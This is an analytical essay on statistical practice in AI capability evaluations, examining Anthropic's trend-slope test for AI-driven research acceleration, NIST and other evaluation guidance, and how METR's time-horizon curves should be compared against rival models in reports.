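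Anthropic used to give each system a set of research tasks that any system capable of speeding up research should be able to do. Failing them was stronger evidence that a system lacked this ability than finding no effect, since a test may be too weak to detect an effect. Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two of these tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them.

One of its replacements is a straight trend line that Anthropic fits to its leading systems' scores over time. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that, to look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier system and divides the slope after the split by the slope before it. A ratio of 2 would mean that scores were rising twice as fast after the split.

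The result depends heavily on where Anthropic splits the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reported a "striking leap" in that system's scores. According to the online essay *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic calculated these ratios:

| Trend split at | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
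| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One ratio is just below 2 and the other is more than twice as large. Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview, so the second ratio depends almost entirely on the difference between two scores. Epoch AI's method of choosing a breakpoint by BIC would not help with such a short stretch of data.

Anthropic's two fits also leave out an important rival, a one-off jump followed by growth at the old rate. With only one leading system after the split at Opus 4.6, a jump and a permanently steeper slope fit equally well, because either can pass exactly through the last point, but they predict different scores for later systems. Mythos 5, from June, scored 161.3, and Opus 5 scored 162.1 about six weeks later, a rise of 0.8 points. Over six weeks, the steepest slope in the table predicts a rise of about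 8 points, the gentler bend about 3.5, and the old slope about 2.

The actual rise of 0.8 points is some evidence against the steepest slope, but it does not distinguish between the other two. Anthropic's 95% intervals extend four or five points on either side of each score, and may be too narrow because they come from refitting the index to random samples of 80% of the benchmarks, which overlap heavily. For a simple average, this method would show only about half the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Opus 5 was also not meant to replace Mythos 5 as the most capable system, and Anthropic leaves it out of the slope calculation.

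The result also depends on the comparison. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, puts Mythos Preview only a month or two ahead of recent AI progress on many high-quality benchmarks, while the steepest slope implies that Anthropic made more than eight months of its usual progress in two months. Mythos Preview could therefore be a much larger step relative to Anthropic's own progress than relative to the industry's.

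A real doubling of the slope would cross Anthropic's threshold only if AI had caused it. *Overview*, a summary of the April card, reports that Anthropic attributed the upward bend to advances by human researchers and was less confident in its conclusion than before. A trend over time cannot test that explanation, because human ideas, extra computing power and AI assistance could all produce the same bend.

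Anthropic judges the cause from internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, and it keeps most of these private for competitive reasons. It describes the gains as substantial for well-specified tasks and concentrated in engineering, with less effect on research judgement. This could explain why large gains for individuals might not double overall progress. If engineering takes half of a project's time and AI doubles its speed, the whole project goes only 1.33 times as fast. If engineering takes four-fifths of the time, doubling its speed makes the project 1.67 times as fast, and a fivefold gain would make it 2.8 times as fast. Outsiders would need to know those shares and speeds to check the conclusion.

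Critics raised this problem before the 2026 cards. *wunan's shortform* quotes a November 2025 comment by Hjalmar Wijk on the Opus 4.5 card. Staff who used Opus 4.5 heavily had reported a median productivity gain of two times and a mean above three. Wijk suspected that these estimates were inflated, but objected that Anthropic had provided "very little evidence ruling out" a dramatic acceleration. Both points can be true, because unreliable estimates of a speed-up don't show that it is small.

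Anthropic has at least stated a margin, a factor of two, which many safety reports fail to do. To show that the effect is below that margin, it would need to publish an upper limit for the part of the acceleration due to AI. It could randomly assign comparable research projects to staff with and without AI assistance and report an interval for the ratio of their speeds. An interval entirely below 2 would support its conclusion for those projects, though Anthropic would still have to show how faster projects affect the overall pace of progress.

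## What evaluation reports should show about rival models

An evaluation report usually shows only one fitted model. Most comparisons between rival curves in AI evaluation came after the original claims, often from outsiders who happened to have the data. Current guidance for evaluators does little to change this, because it covers the uncertainty of a score more fully than the choice of the statistical model behind it.

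### Current guidance

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), an early attempt to bring ordinary statistical practice to AI benchmarks, Evan Miller recommends reporting standard errors for average scores, adjusting them when questions come in related groups, and comparing two AI systems question by question. These methods help show whether one system outscored another by luck. They don't compare rival models of how success depends on task length or release date, because the scores are plain averages.

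In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that NIST wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. An evaluator could do both with a single fitted curve, without testing it against a rival model.

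A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a system's success rate on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its success rate on the wider population of similar questions. If a system always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without good evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

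Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a mixed model, which treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a distribution. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, urges evaluators to adopt an explicit model and disclose its assumptions, some of which they can check. On results from 22 AI systems and three benchmarks, the mixed model gave accuracy figures similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. This comparison shows how much precision the extra assumptions add. Simple averages are not a rival in the sense used here, because they would support much the same conclusion.

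The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* framework (2025) comes closest to recommending rival models, since its method includes formal comparison between statistical models. The *STREAM* standard (2025), written for reports on chemical and biological tests, focuses on having developers disclose what they tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decisions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) in July as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide tells them to specify what they want to measure, and why, before they run any tests, and advises them to consider statistical power when choosing a benchmark. It does not cover the interpretation of results, and it leaves studies of human uplift and the special problems of testing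 agents on long tasks to other documents. Most of the disputed claims about time horizons and biological risk fall into those areas.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", invites comments on a first draft until 22 February 2027. It would be useful to require evaluators to record their margin for uplift before a trial begins.

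### Ranking AI systems is a different task

A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores. Comparing statistical models means looking for the formula that best describes those scores. An evaluation report can rank systems thoroughly without comparing statistical models, and the omission is easy to miss because "model" can mean either an AI system or a formula.

"Held-out" can refer to questions or to results. The company Scale AI worked with NIST on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy explains that the data is held out so that AI systems cannot have seen it before the test. Analysts comparing statistical models hold out results instead, and the questions may be public. Keeping questions secret protects a ranking from systems that have memorised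 the answers, but it does not test whether a success curve has the right shape.

Systems or tasks with equal scores can also require different statistical models. NIST describes two sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of AI systems averaged roughly 83% on both. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less when a system repeated the same question but more from one question to another.

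Two systems with the same average score can differ in how much they benefit from repeated attempts. For example, one hypothetical system always answers the same 83 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. If a user can check answers and allows three attempts, the first system still solves 83% of the questions, but the second solves 99.5%. The user could not tell which system to choose from a report that gave only the average score, however small its standard error.

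### What each approach needs from a report

Supporters of the different methods would look for different numbers.

| Basis for judging a fit | What readers need to see |
|---|---|
| Null baseline | The fit of a trivial model to the same results |
| Likelihood ratio | Every candidate's log-likelihood on the same results, and its number of fitted parameters |
| Error rates | The rule for choosing between candidates, fixed before the results came in |
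| Bayes factor | The priors, and how much the Bayes factor changes under other reasonable priors |
| Held-out prediction | What the analyst held out, the scores, and the standard error of their differences |
| Absolute check | The feature checked, with its value in real and simulated data |

Statisticians who prefer different comparison methods would agree on more than the table suggests. They all need candidate models fitted to the same observations and scored on the same scale, and they can compute most of the numbers from the individual results. A Bayesian who has a list of tasks with their lengths, passes and failures can supply a prior and compute a Bayes factor even if the author reported only AIC.

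Readers can't recover other information from a list of passes and failures, such as what decision the evaluation was meant to inform, how many curves the analyst tried, and which ones the analyst chose after seeing the data. An evaluator with little time should therefore write down the history of the analysis first and leave extra statistics to others.

A report that satisfied all of these readers would contain:

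1. The claim, and the decision it is meant to inform.
2. The candidate models, why the evaluator included each one, and whether that was before or after seeing the results.
3. Each candidate's number of fitted parameters, the quantity the fit minimises, any weights, and the scale on which it measures errors.
4. The differences between the candidates' scores, with standard errors that allow for related tasks and repeated attempts.
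5. At least one check of whether the best candidate could have produced the real results.
6. Each candidate's answer at the point that matters for the decision.
7. The individual results and the code, or the name of an outside party that has examined them.

An error at METR shows why the third item matters. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes when fitting each AI system's curve, instead of finding the maximum-likelihood curve. This made every curve slightly too shallow. According to METR, correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The formula was a two-parameter logistic curve before and after the correction, so readers could not have found the problem from a report that gave only the formula.

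Weights need the same attention because they determine which tasks a score represents. Nguyen and Fithian explain that a score that weights tasks equally measures performance on a random task, while one that weights task families equally measures performance on a random family. METR's standard curve beat the shared-slope version on only one of their 12 measures, the score for 50% horizons with all tasks weighted equally. An analyst who wanted to defend the standard curve could have reported only that measure.

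### The checklist applied to one time horizon

METR estimates the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Suppose a company wants to know whether the system would complete at least half of the software tasks that take a professional eight hours. The table applies the checklist to three of METR's curves. The success rates in the last three rows follow from each curve's 50% and 80% horizons, and the other figures are published.

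| | Logistic, own slope | Logistic, shared slope | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | 2 per system | 1 per system, plus 1 shared | 2 per system |
| Prediction of held-out task families | Close to Weibull | Best | Close to own slope |
| Score differences with standard errors | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Unanimous results, all systems (real figure 83%) | Missing | About 60% | Missing |
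| 50% horizon, all tasks | 12 hours | 8.4 hours | 11 hours |
| 50% horizon, adjusted for errors in task length | 7.6 hours | 7.9 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 50% horizon, private tasks only, adjusted | 5.3 hours | 5.6 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Success on eight-hour tasks, all tasks | 56% | 51% | 55% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks, adjusted | 49% | 50% | 46% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks, private tasks only, adjusted | 42% | 43% | 39% |

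All three curves give success rates above 50% on the unadjusted data. After the adjustment for errors in task length, none is clearly above 50%, and on private tasks all three are well below it. In each row of success rates, the curves differ by at most five percentage points, while treating the data differently changes each curve's estimate by 8 to 16 points. For this company, the dispute over which tasks to include therefore matters more than the dispute over which curve to use.

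The horizons make the disagreement look larger than it is. They range from 5.2 to 12 hours, more than a factor of two, while the success rates range from 39% to 56%. Success falls slowly with task length in this region, so a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a lot. With METR's usual uncertainty from its sample of tasks, a factor of two in each direction, the own-slope curve's success rate on eight-hour tasks could be anywhere from 46% to 66%. The company can conclude that the system completes very roughly half of such tasks, but it can't tell whether the true rate is above or below half.

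The private tasks should have their own row because a reasonable evaluator could have used only those. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The lower horizon on private tasks may therefore reflect a different mix of work, since Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation problems.

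Some gaps in the table would be easy to fill. METR showed the held-out errors in a chart, which shows how the curves rank but not how strongly the results support that ranking. A table of each curve's score on each of the 79 task families would let readers calculate a standard error for any difference. METR also computed only point estimates for the adjusted horizons, without intervals. That gap matters more because the adjustment changes the answer to the company's question.

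### Who chooses the rivals

Evaluators know their tasks best, so they are well placed to suggest plausible rival models. But they also have a stake in the result and can choose weak rivals. Critics have the opposite interest, and some propose curves whose only justification is a close fit.

Work on METR's data suggests that neither evaluators nor outside analysts need to choose rival models alone. Hamilton, an outside analyst, fitted a Weibull curve to METR's results, and METR then included that curve in its own comparison. Nguyen and Fithian later used the best performer in METR's comparison, the logistic curve with a shared slope, as the model to beat, although METR's standard curve would have been easier to beat.

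Outside analysts can also improve a model that failed in its first version, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's flexible curves. They think the first version probably failed because METR fitted a separate curve to each AI system. If METR had reported only that "flexible curves" predict badly, readers might have given up on all such models. A report should describe a failed model in enough detail for someone else to improve it.

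A reasonable minimum is three models: the evaluator's usual one, a simpler one, and the plausible one whose results would most weaken the claim. The third is the hardest to choose honestly. The evaluator could ask a named outsider to choose it, which would take little effort and make any later accusation of picking weak rivals less convincing.

### Fixing the candidates in advance

The reason to choose candidate models before seeing the results is that one can score best by luck. METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. If all twelve curves were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would be about 1.6 standard errors above the average. An analyst who reported only the best-scoring curve and its nearest neighbour would make an ordinary chance result look like a finding.

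But a strict rule would have prevented a useful discovery, because METR found the shared slope while investigating its mistaken penalty. Nguyen and Fithian divided the data differently and confirmed the shared slope's advantage, although both comparisons used the same suite of tasks. Candidates fixed in advance can also all be wrong, as the planned success rates in the biology trial were.

These arguments favour recording models that are added late rather than banning them. The International Network advises evaluators who revise a test's instructions or scoring rules to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Analysts could keep the same kind of log for statistical models. Readers could then give less weight to a curve that was added late, and analysts could test it properly on the next batch of tasks. The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update are an obvious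 place to start testing its shared slope.

### Whether small evaluations can afford this

Fitting a second curve to existing results usually takes a few seconds of computing, but some refinements take more work. To adjust for errors in task length, METR created 200 artificial datasets at each level of added noise and refitted the curve to every one. Nguyen and Fithian had to write a special algorithm for their item-response model. A small organisation may reasonably leave these refinements to others.

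Gathering enough results to tell the candidate models apart is the expensive part. Evaluators can get more information from the same number of runs by using more tasks and making fewer attempts at each. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, eight attempts at each of 60 tasks provide about as much information as 107 independent results. Two attempts at each of 240 tasks also take 480 runs, but provide about as much information as 320 independent results.

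But evaluators who add new tasks must time people on them as well as run AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. An eight-hour task therefore takes about 32 hours of professional work, and 20 more would take about 640 hours, before any AI system is tested. The International Network tells evaluators to balance statistical power against cost, and regards it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

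A small evaluation can meet the requirement to show rival models by reporting the estimates from two curves and stating that the results do not show which fits better. It does not have to identify a winner, and critics of comparison requirements are right that few small evaluations could, as the near-tie between models A and B showed. *HiBayES* is meant to work even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which suggests that its developers did not think formal comparison was only for large evaluations.

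An evaluator can also avoid fitting rival models by making a narrower claim. "The system solved 11 of 20 tasks that take people about an hour" needs an uncertainty interval but no fitted curve. The case for testing rival models is strong when an evaluator reports a number from outside the observed range, or one that depends more on the curve than on the data, such as a 99% horizon.

### One headline figure or a range

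A single figure from a fixed method is easy to quote and to compare over time. If METR switched curves whenever a new one scored slightly better, some changes in its chart would come from the new curve and others from the AI systems, and most readers could not tell which. METR would also have to recalculate every earlier horizon with each switch. This is a good reason to keep a standard model even after a rival has beaten it by a small margin.

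A report that gives a single figure hides the choice of model from the readers least able to notice it. A range of estimates across candidate models would reveal that choice, but its width depends on which models are included. An author can widen the range by adding a bad curve or narrow it by leaving out a good one. Readers may also mistake the range for a confidence interval, although a range across METR's curves would leave out the larger uncertainty from its sample of tasks.

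If every serious candidate model leads to the same decision, the report can headline one figure from the standard model and put the others in a table. If the models' results fall on different sides of the decision threshold, the headline should include the disagreement.

Sometimes a report hardly needs to give a range if it chooses a quantity that varies little between the rival models. The claim that Opus 4.6 completes somewhat more than half of eight-hour tasks holds under all three unadjusted curves, while the claim of a 12-hour horizon holds under only one. Neither claim holds for private tasks, so a headline would still have to say which tasks it covers.

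### Checking results that rest on confidential data

METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that developers cannot train AI systems on them, but outsiders have still refitted its curves. They can compare a logistic curve with a Weibull without seeing the tasks. The analysis by Nguyen and Fithian needed only a table whose rows identify the AI system, task, task family, and attempt, and record whether the attempt succeeded and how long the task takes people.

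Outsiders cannot tell from that table whether the automatic scoring was fair, or whether long tasks are hard for some reason other than length. Someone independent has to read the tasks to answer those questions.

In biology or cybersecurity, even a table of results might be sensitive if, for example, it shows which step of a dangerous procedure AI systems help with most. Evaluators can replace the names of steps with numbers. If this still reveals too much, they can keep the results in a secure environment and let outside analysts submit code to run on them.

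NIST already runs a related programme, which tests AI systems on datasets their developers cannot see, beginning with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). To check a developer's statistical claims, an outsider would instead need to run their own models on the developer's results without seeing those results.

The usefulness of such a check would depend on the terms of access. An outsider who may only rerun the developer's code can find arithmetic errors, and perhaps a mistake like METR's penalty, but cannot show that a different curve fits just as well. To do that, the outsider needs permission to fit new rival models and to publish every model's score and its prediction at the point of decision, including any results that contradict the developer's conclusion.
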